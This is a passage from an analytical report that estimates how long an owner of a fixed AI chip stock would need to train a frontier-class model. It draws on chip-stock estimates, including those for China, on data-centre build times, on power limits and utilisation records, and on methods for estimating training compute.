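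Epoch AI's estimates imply a similar total for the chips inside China, roughly 2 million H100e. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's stock. According to a comment on ChinaTalk's article, a Chinese official gave a figure of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second (one petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP) for the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit speed, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit speed.

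Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk includes both and gets more than an eighth. A third estimate, from Epoch AI's work on customs records, is based on where chips ended up rather than who owns them. It puts China's share at about 10% of the total since 2022.

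Estimates of smuggled chips differ in both the number and the type of chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Its full model gave about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. ChinaTalk used the CNAS model's estimate for 2024 and added its own for 2025. Epoch AI's chip count for the two years is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100 equivalents is 47% higher because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

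The main unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80% has been detected. It combined two estimates, one based on reports of chips diverted from legitimate buyers and the other on evidence of sales inside China. The first gave 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million) and the second 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either. That would be justified if the two estimates had independent errors, but some of the same cases appear in both. Estimates of smuggling can also change abruptly, as when news of a single criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

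Analysts now largely agree on how many chips Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, produced in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates 805,000. Figures for 2024 differ more. SemiAnalysis gives 507,000 chips, while Blablová and Rahman cite reports of 200,000 for the main model. It is less certain how much useful computation these chips deliver than how many there are.

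China's stock is also growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, which is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's total for all earlier domestic production. Nvidia's expected output for the year is 23 million H100e. Imports could change China's position much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so that would more than double ChinaTalk's total.

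### Worn-out and outdated chips

Like Epoch AI's sales database, ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have stopped working, so it could greatly overstate the working stock of an owner whose supply of good chips ended years ago. Nearly half of China's legal imports, measured in H100e, are chip models that the United States had barred Nvidia from selling there by October 2023, so almost all of those chips are now at least three years old.

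How many of these chips still work depends on the failure rate, for which there is little evidence. The Princeton centre gives a lifespan of one to three years, while Epoch AI considers three to six years typical. China's legally imported stock of 460,000 H100e would have fallen to about 245,000 if every chip lasted exactly three years, but nearly all of it would still work if they lasted six.

A chip can also become obsolete while it still works. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design to train frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute at release. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the median time from the chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years. These figures slightly overstate how long the chips were in use, because developers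 often publish a model weeks or months after training it. But the analysis leaves out designs used for frontier models in the previous seven months, and some of those may last longer.

Developers in this record could usually replace old chips with better ones, but the owner of a fixed stock cannot and so has no reason to discard a slow chip that still works and is worth the electricity. A forecaster should therefore subtract failed chips from the stock but not obsolete ones, because the H100e conversion already accounts for their lower speed. Old chips may still cause trouble in a large run if they have too little memory or current software no longer supports them.

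### How large the error is

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the median. The errors found so far are smaller. The Blackwell count was too low by a factor of about 1.2, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data describes a mistake in handling Oracle's chips that inflated the world total by about 5%. For a single owner, the share of the chips is uncertain as well as the total.

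Some errors cancel when a forecast compares two owners. If Nvidia's prices were lower than analysts assume, both owners would have more chips than estimated, but the ratio would stay about the same. Epoch AI warns that two companies' uncertainty intervals can overlap even when it is clear which company has more chips. The cancellation helps with a moving bar, where the owner's stock matters relative to the leaders' stocks, but not with a fixed one.

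For a large company that buys its chips openly, a reasonable default is to assume the chip count could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. ChinaTalk's range for China as a whole corresponds to a factor of about 1.7, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone corresponds to about 2.4. If the estimate of 100,000 H100e could be off by a factor of 1.5, the 165-day run could take from 110 to 248 days. With a factor of 2.4, it could take from 69 to 397 days.

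## Construction evidence: how long chips take to become usable

Before a chip can contribute to a large training run, it needs a building, electricity, cooling and a fast network linking it to the other chips. The owner also has to commission the system, which means testing all this equipment together under load. The amount of work left depends on whether the chips already run in one cluster, run at several sites or sit in storage.

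### Chips that already work

If the chips already run in one cluster, the owner only has to move other work off them. A change of user at Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, gives some idea of how long this takes. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of the site's computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic had started doing so by 1 June. An owner that only has to stop its own jobs might need days.

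A cluster can lose capacity after it starts working. While xAI was replacing cooling equipment at Colossus 1 in autumn 2025, the site's estimated capacity fell from 276,000 H100e to 209,000 for at least a month. If a loss of that size lasted seven weeks, it would add about 12 days to a training run.

Chips at several sites are also ready to work, but perhaps not on the same training run. Connections between sites are usually slower than connections within one, so the chips spend more time waiting for one another's results. The owner can make the chips exchange results less often, but the model may then learn less from the same computation. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* quotes an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis that refers to training across several data centres as something developers already do. Large developers have published little about how much speed they lose, so a forecaster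 has to assume a range for the loss.

The slowdown from splitting chips between sites has an upper limit, because the owner can use the largest site alone. Suppose the company with 100,000 H100e has 60,000 at one site and 40,000 at another. The larger site alone would finish the 165-day run in 276 days, so using both is worthwhile only if the combined speed drops by less than 40%. With a 10% drop, the run would take 184 days. If the company planned to use only a quarter of its stock for the final run, the split would not slow it, because either site has room for 25,000 H100e.

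Chips listed under one site may not share a network. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network links them.

### Chips in storage

How soon stored chips become usable depends on what their future site still lacks. If a powered and cooled building is ready, installing 100,000 H100e takes roughly one to three months. NVIDIA reports that training at Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived, though not with the full cluster. According to Epoch AI's dates, the site grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100e in 22 days. Oracle began delivering racks to Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, in June 2025. The first building was fully operational with 127,000 H100e by late September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

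Chips take longer to become usable if the building is unfinished. Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow for interior work, racks and networking, and assumes a longer delay if power or cooling is late. Building from the ground up typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). For the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years.

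The table shows how capacity grew at three sites, based on Epoch AI's estimates, including those in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Site | Work began | First chips working | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 25,000 H100e on day 109 | 100,000 on day 131; 200,000 on day 299 |
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 127,000 H100e on day 483 | 255,000 on day 572; 509,000 on day 722; 764,000 on day 832; 1,019,000 on day 884 |
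| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 278,000 H100e on day 233 | 556,000 on day 402; 1,112,000 on day 472 |

xAI built Colossus 1 exceptionally fast. It announced the project on 5 June 2024, according to Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*, and had 100,000 chips running by 2 September. The company started with a former Electrolux factory, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, records that mobile generators arrived in June. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says others had told the company to expect 24 months.

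The builder Crusoe started on bare land at Abilene. The first two buildings had electricity within a year, according to Crusoe (2025), but the first became fully operational only in September 2025 and the second in December. Crusoe announced the other six in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the last two became operational on 1 November 2026, partly by assuming that they progressed as quickly as an earlier building.

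### Fitting a ramp to the dates

Each site's capacity stays at zero for months and then climbs in large steps, so a straight line drawn from the first day of construction would show chips working long before they could. For the first 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1, such a line gives an average starting date of day 66. If each batch started on the date in the table, the true average was day 126.

A forecaster should separate the dead time, before any chip works, from the ramp that follows. The total delay is the dead time plus the average wait during the ramp, which is half the ramp's length if the ramp is linear.

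Abilene has enough dated capacity figures to fit a line. A least-squares fit to the five figures, starting with the first building, gives growth of about 2,100 H100e a day. The line rises from zero in mid-August 2025 to 1,019,000 H100e in mid-December 2026, a ramp of 16 months. The average chip comes online in mid-April 2026.

An S-curve allows for a slow start and a slow finish. The usual form is

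**N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))**

where N is the number of working H100e, K is the complete stock, m is the date when half of it works and k sets the steepness. For a fixed stock, K is already known. Rearranging the formula gives ln(N / (K − N)) = k(t − m), which is a straight line in t, so the forecaster can calculate the left-hand side for each date and fit a line as before. The final date has to be left out, because N equals K there and the logarithm is infinite.

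For Abilene, this method gives k = 0.0085 per day and m = 10 May 2026. Since the curve is symmetrical, m is also the average starting date. The S-curve fits the end of the project poorly: it has only 82% of the capacity working on 1 November 2026, compared with 91% on the straight line and 100% in Epoch AI's estimate. But the two average starting dates are only about three weeks apart. If every chip in a building waited until the whole building was operational, the average would be 11 June. These differences are small compared with the 16 months before the first building was operational.

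These ramps may be slower than a ramp using a fixed stock would be, because the builders were still receiving chips during construction. An owner with all the chips in storage would not have to wait for deliveries.

For the company with 100,000 H100e, installing stored chips in a finished building would add roughly two to six weeks to the 165-day run. Converting an old factory as fast as xAI did would bring the total to 291 days. Building on bare land at the pace of Abilene's first building would bring it to about 648 days, with construction taking about three times as long as training.

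### Why larger stocks take longer

Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing stock adds about a year to its lead time, the interval between planning a new model and deploying it. It bases this on estimates of what limits expansion at each level of spending.

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
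| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A line fitted to the midpoints of the last five rows rises by about 1.15 years for each tenfold increase, which supports the headline figure. The same essay later refers to eight months per tenfold increase without explaining the difference.

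Epoch AI assumes that investors wait to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, and concludes that growth in computing will slow. The argument concerns a laboratory's total stock of computing, so training runs could keep growing for a year or two if the laboratory gave them a larger share of it. Epoch AI also accepts that builders could shorten lead times, for instance by applying for permits before they have funding or by drawing on a large government programme.

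The predicted slowdown is hard to see so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The prediction concerns laboratories' total stocks rather than single data centres, but OpenAI's estimated stock also more than quadrupled during 2025.

The owner of a fixed stock already has the chips, so only the table's rows on data centres and power plants apply. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $5.3 billion when it had 100,000 H100e, and that Abilene cost $31 billion for ten times as much computing capacity. The table would suggest one to two years for a site like Colossus 1 and two to three years for one like Abilene, which took 2.4 years. xAI built both of its sites about a year faster than the table suggests, but the second, with roughly eleven times the capacity, took 11 months longer than the first. This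 suggests that even a fast builder needs more time for a larger stock, though with so few sites it could be a coincidence.

### Power as a limit

Stored or newly installed chips can run only if they have enough electricity. The number running at any time is the smaller of two figures: the number installed, and the available power divided by the power each chip needs.

Colossus 1 needed 139 MW to power the computing equipment for its first 100,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts for each chip and its share of the servers and network. To account for cooling and other building systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power for computing equipment by 1.2 at peak for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, each H100 needs 1,946 watts, so a site with 100 MW can run about 51,000 of them. If the example company had only 100 MW, its 165-day run would take 322 days.

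Newer chips do more work per watt. Abilene's Blackwells need 809 watts per H100e before cooling, so with them the same 100 MW would support about 88,000 H100e and the run would take 187 days. An owner with a mixed stock and too little power should therefore run the most efficient chips first. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which would put the number of H100s between 37,000 and 72,000.

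Getting more power from the grid can take years. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that by April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts (GW) from large users, mostly data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. They think 311 GW of those requests are for data centres that nobody will build, but the real projects still have to go through the same process.

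Local opposition adds to the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, and that New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most bans and pauses affect places with few serious projects. Maine, for example, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW of data centres planned. Limits on new permits matter much more to an owner whose chips are in storage without a site than to one whose chips are already running.

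Some builders avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) finds that at least three of the project's seven US sites will use on-site gas plants, which probably saves time but costs more. xAI powers Colossus 2 with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview reports that xAI's main rental partner has committed about 1,140 MW of turbines.

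On-site generation still depends on fuel and permits. At a Stargate site in New Mexico, Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. The fuel cells also need gas, and the planned pipeline ran into trouble with state and federal authorities. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although operations were publicly scheduled to start in late 2026.

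### Announced and actual completion dates

An owner's announced schedule is useful evidence, but the announced milestone may not be the one a forecaster needs. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected Abilene's first two buildings to have power in the first half of the year. Crusoe says it met that date, but one building became fully operational about three months after the end of June and the other about six months after.

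Claims about finished work also need checking. xAI says it doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips in 92 days, but Epoch AI's dates for reaching 100,000 and 200,000 chips are 168 days apart. xAI may have started counting later. In January 2026, Elon Musk, xAI's founder, claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that satellite images showed only enough cooling for about 350 MW. Epoch AI later estimated that the site reached 946 MW of power for computing in June.

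The next table compares planned and actual durations. The Nebius site is a New Jersey data centre whose developer, DataOne, had never built one in the United States. The ratios are based on time since the announcement, except New Mexico's, which is based on time since the planned start of construction.

| Project and milestone | Announced date | Actual date or latest estimate | Actual duration ÷ planned duration |
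|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, first 25 MW | July 2025 | October 2025 | 1.75 |
| Nebius, 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | November 2026 | 1.3 |
| Stargate New Mexico, first operation | Late 2026 | 2029 | About 3 or more |

DataOne put up the Nebius building quickly but took much longer to install its electrical and cooling equipment, partly because suppliers delivered late. Even so, Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry.

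Independent forecasts slip too. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's buildings were operational and that the site would be complete by the end of September. It later moved its operational date for the third and fourth buildings to May and its completion date for the site to November.

Knuhtsen and colleagues chose Nebius and New Mexico to illustrate delays, so these projects are not a random sample. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) reports that 26% of 110 large projects due in 2025 slipped into 2026. The research firm Sightline Climate, which collected these figures, expected delays at 30 to 50% of the projects due in 2026. The 26% figure may miss projects that finished late but still in 2025.

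Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object that Sightline's 2026 forecast includes many speculative projects that were never likely to open on time. Over six months, their own forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and a stable forecast can still be inaccurate. But the objection is fair for projects that exist only as announcements, and a forecaster should not give those a completion date.

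If the owner of a project already under construction promises a date for first power, the forecaster can add three to six months to reach full operation, as at Abilene. Any promised date also needs an allowance for delay. If an owner promises full operation in 12 months, Sightline's figures suggest at least even odds of finishing roughly on time. If the project is late, it would take 15 months at Abilene's ratio or 21 at Nebius's, and a dispute like New Mexico's could add years. The later dates deserve more weight for a first-time builder.

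## Training records: how much of the stock reaches the final model

Even when every chip in a stock is installed and working, most of the stock's peak speed doesn't go into training the final model. The basic division accounts for these losses with two numbers, utilisation and the final-run share. Training records give some idea of their values.

### Utilisation while the chips run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, a number that training adjusts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for utilisation, which is the tokens processed per second multiplied by the operations each token needs, divided by the chips' peak speed. It recommends aiming for more than 40% and looking for a fault if utilisation falls below 30%. Poor placement alone can greatly reduce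 utilisation, since spreading a job at random over a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

Some older records are high. ByteDance reached 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 chips with a 175-billion-parameter model, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Two disclosures from 2026 are much lower. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31% on up to 512 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The company Reflection trained its first open-weight model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Utilisation was 21% in steady running and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

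Beam's design probably explains part of this. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token. The measure counts operations only for those 23 billion, but the chips also have to send each token to wherever the right parameters are stored. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that engineers have had less practice optimising such models than conventional "dense" ones, which use every parameter on every token.

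Utilisation can also improve during a run. ByteDance started two long runs with simple code and kept replacing it with faster versions. By the end, the dense model was training 1.25 times as fast as at the start, and the mixture-of-experts model 1.58 times as fast. A forecaster who applies the figure from the end of a run to the whole run will therefore predict too short a time.

Some sources use "utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip is busy. By this measure, *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of one developer's cluster, reports a median of 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines. That figure can't be used in the basic division, because no large training run comes near 98.4% of peak speed.

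### Interruptions and checkpoints

The chips in a large run have to stay synchronized, so one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, during the 54 days of training mentioned earlier. Meta still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then, which on average is half the interval between saves. Reflection saved a checkpoint of Beam every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes of training, so the run typically lost six or seven minutes of work per failure.

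Saving more often loses less work but may pause training more often. If each save stops training for d seconds, saves are τ seconds apart and failures are M seconds apart on average, the share of time lost to pauses and repeated work is about

**d/τ + τ/(2M)**

The loss is smallest when τ = √(2dM), where it equals √(2d/M). *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures (M) for Llama 3. In Wan and colleagues' tests on 16,384 chips, a conventional save stopped training for 13 seconds (d). With these figures, the best interval between saves is 8 minutes and the loss is about 5%. ByteDance's own method reduced the pause to 0.02 seconds, which would cut the loss to 0.2%.

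Checkpoints do not shorten the restart itself. Beam had 103 recoveries, and the median time before training resumed was 9.7 minutes. It then took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Only 77% of the 21.9 days of pretraining went into steps that Reflection kept. The rest included 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. A relaunch with accumulated fixes raised the share from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, so a newcomer may lose much of its time early and then improve quickly.

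Losses can be far worse. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites a run that should have taken about 25 days and took about 57. By contrast, ByteDance reached up to 97% effective training time on 9,600 chips, with a recovery system it had used for over a year.

| Run | Chips | Period recorded | Utilisation (16-bit peak) | Interruptions | Effective time |
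|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 35% (calculated) | 466 | Over 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 54 days | 35% (calculated) | Not given | Not given |
| ByteDance dense model (2025) | 9,600 Hoppers | 3 months | Not given | 175 | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance mixture-of-experts model (2025) | 9,600 Hoppers | 1 month | Not given | 125 | Up to 97% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 A100s | 23 days | 21% | Not given | Not given |
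| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days | 18% | 103 | 77% |

The two calculated figures come from dividing training compute by chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. The 35% already accounts for any stoppages in those hours.

All of these runs used far fewer than 100,000 chips. More chips mean more failures, and each failure stops more chips. Meta lost up to 17 minutes per interruption, and ByteDance's dense run lost about 22 minutes per incident. If failures per chip and the time lost per failure stayed the same, effective time on 100,000 chips would be roughly 40% based on Meta's record and 70% based on ByteDance's. These estimates are probably too low, because software errors and planned restarts don't multiply with the number of chips,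 and developers can speed up recovery. ByteDance cut the time to restart 16,384 chips after a code change from nearly 13 minutes to about one. Even so, a 90% effective time on 16,000 chips may not carry over to a run six times as large.

Developers also repeat work on purpose. Wan and colleagues describe a run on 1,000 chips that restarted 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers were changing the code. Sometimes they went back several steps to check that a new version gave the same results. DeepSeek reports no such rollbacks, and Meta says training instability never forced it to intervene. But these records all cover models that developers finished and published, so they provide little evidence of how often a large run fails completely.

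### A hindcast of run time

We can test the basic division on three finished runs. The predictions below assume 35% utilisation, as for the example company, and that every chip worked on the run throughout. We calculate the required compute for DeepSeek-V3 and Beam as six operations times active parameters times tokens.

| Model | Required FLOP (pretraining) | Predicted run time | Actual run time | Error |
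|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 78 days | 89 days | −13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 54 days | 54 days | −1% |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 days | 22 days | −64% |

The Llama prediction almost exactly matches the reported 30.84 million chip-hours, which would also take 16,384 chips 78 days. Fewer chips may have been working during the other 11 days.

The DeepSeek result is partly luck. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, but used only about 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The actual duration is calculated as chip-hours divided by the number of chips, so it would miss any days when the cluster stood idle.

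For Beam, the prediction is too short by a factor of 2.7. Even 30% utilisation, the bottom of the typical range, gives only 9 days. With the 18% utilisation and 77% effective time that Reflection measured, the calculation gives 20 days, 8% below the actual 21.9. The arithmetic therefore works, but the usual utilisation assumption was far too high for a new developer with new chips. Over the whole run, Beam's pretraining used about 13% of the chips' peak. At that rate, the example company's 165-day run would take about 450 days.

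GPT-4.5 may be another case of low utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If its training compute was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips averaged between 5% and 21% of their peak. But Epoch AI has better evidence for the cluster and the duration than for the compute, so the compute estimate could be too low.

For a developer with experience on the same kind of chip, 30 to 40% of the 16-bit peak seems a reasonable assumption after accounting for stoppages. For a newcomer, the range should extend down to 13% or lower.

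### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In 2024 this could take very little chip time. DeepSeek-V3's post-training (all the training after pretraining and the extension to longer texts) took 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. That total excludes earlier research, and DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.6%.

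Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, it used 2.2 times as much chip time as pretraining. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and an intermediate stage of about four days add up to 54 days, so a forecast of pretraining alone would have covered about 40% of that time. Reflection says the model was still improving with more reinforcement learning, which gives other developers a reason to do more of it too.

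The chips do far fewer useful operations per second in this stage. About 80% of Beam's chips were generating attempts at tasks rather than updating the model. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips read many parameters from memory but do little arithmetic with them. Attempts also vary in length, and some wait for outside software to finish, so the chips that update the model may run short of completed attempts. Long texts lower utilisation even in ordinary training. Beam's fell to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000.

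There is no settled figure for utilisation in reinforcement learning. Utilisation stayed well below 10% in EngGPT2's post-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix.

The difference matters even if reinforcement learning is a small share of the FLOP. If it accounts for a tenth of the example company's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and runs at 5% utilisation, while the rest runs at 35%, the total time rises from 165 days to 264. Forecasters should therefore estimate the two stages separately, and use chip-days for reinforcement learning where a developer has published them.

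Failures do less damage in this stage. If a machine that generates attempts breaks down, the others can usually continue, and only about 16% of the failures in Beam's reinforcement learning affected the part that updates the model. But some post-training has to wait for people. Meta collected new human judgements of Llama 3's answers in each of six rounds, and extra chips would not have sped up the judging.

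### Experiments and serving users

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much of a developer's research computing goes into final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the Zhipu AI mentioned earlier), disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each year's spending to the models released in a period starting one quarter later, since developers pay for computing some months before a release. They converted each model's training compute into chip-hours, assuming 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

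Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models the companies never released. The rest therefore already includes failed runs, so deducting them again from a forecast that uses these ratios would count them twice.

The ratios compare spending, and Denain and Wu warn that a comparison in FLOP would look different because experiments use chips less efficiently. *SAKURAONE* supports this, reporting median utilisation of around 20% for jobs on one or two machines, even by the generous measure of how often a chip is busy. Spending is still the better measure for the basic division, provided each chip-hour costs about the same, because the formula accounts for efficiency separately.

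*SAKURAONE* also finds that large jobs took most of the chip time. This is consistent with the low ratios, because a large job can be a full-scale test or further training of an existing model rather than a final run.

Three companies are enough to show that OpenAI was not a special case, but too few to fix a percentage. MiniMax's ratio depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the ratio falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4 to 23.5%), which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's true ratio may be lower than 12.3%, since its disclosure covers only computing bought from outside suppliers. All three companies were also developing several models and getting more chips, so an owner with a fixed stock and a single model to finish might divide its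 chips quite differently.

A yearly average can mislead, as OpenAI's figures show. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI relied on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter. Final runs were about 7% of the total. If the example company used 7% of its stock for its final run, matching Grok 4 would take more than six years.

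But OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than 7% of its chips. Interpolating between Epoch AI's year-end estimates suggests OpenAI had around 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, when the run was probably under way. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been 20 to 50% of that stock. At those shares, the example company would need 11 to 27 months. A forecaster should use the share of chips assigned to the final run while it is under way, and count earlier experiments as preparation time.

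OpenAI could add chips as the share of its computing used to serve users grew from about a quarter in 2024 to half in 2025. With a fixed stock, an owner facing the same growth would have to take chips from training or turn users away.

### Newcomers and followers

A frontier developer has to test many ideas to find the few that work. A follower can read about the successful ones, train on a leading model's outputs, or at least know that a result is possible. It should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to use more of its computing for the final run. A first-time developer without access to published methods lacks both the leaders' findings and experience of its own.

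Even public methods may need testing and changes before another developer can use them. Reflection borrowed much of Beam's design and software from other developers, including DeepSeek's method for spreading work among the experts. It still tested every change on a series of smaller models, because a method that works with one developer's data and chips may not work with another's. When Reflection moved to Nvidia's newer chips, it found that a standard piece of software gave wrong results with its planned design, so it changed the design.

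Such tests take a lot of computation when the test models are near full size. Reflection's test models had between 0.3 and 6 billion active parameters, compared with 23.4 billion in Beam. If the largest had used as much data per parameter as Beam, each would have taken nearly 7% as much computation as the final run. Ten tests of that size would add about 109 days of preparation to the example company's 165-day run, or more if the experiments ran less efficiently.

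The company data don't establish how much a follower saves. MiniMax, whose ratio was highest, fits the theory, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to use as training data. But Claude's answers would hardly help to train a video model, and without its video models MiniMax's ratio is about the same as that of Z.ai, another follower, whose ratio is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI points out that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the leaders has not removed the need for experiments. Neither company's data show what a first-time developer would need, because both had released models before the period covered.

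## Trend evidence: how much compute a frontier-class model needs

The size of the stock and its useful speed determine how many FLOP an owner can deliver in a day. To turn that into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how many FLOP a frontier-class model takes. Leading developers rarely publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Estimating a past model's compute

One method is to count the operations. Of the roughly six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, two make the prediction and four work out how the parameter should change. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

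**6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

The other method starts from the hardware. The same model took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, in which the chips could have done 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed. At a typical utilisation of 30 to 50%, they would have done 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the first method's estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

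Developers of closed models often disclose too little for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but individual errors can be much larger. In Epoch AI's tests, the method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models because the extra computation they do while working through a problem before answering also raises their scores.

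Epoch AI's two lower confidence labels allow for errors of a factor of 10 or 31 in either direction. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest range, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the chips and training time. With an error that large, the example company's seven-day run to match GPT-4 could take from five hours to seven months.

### Published estimates

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main basis |
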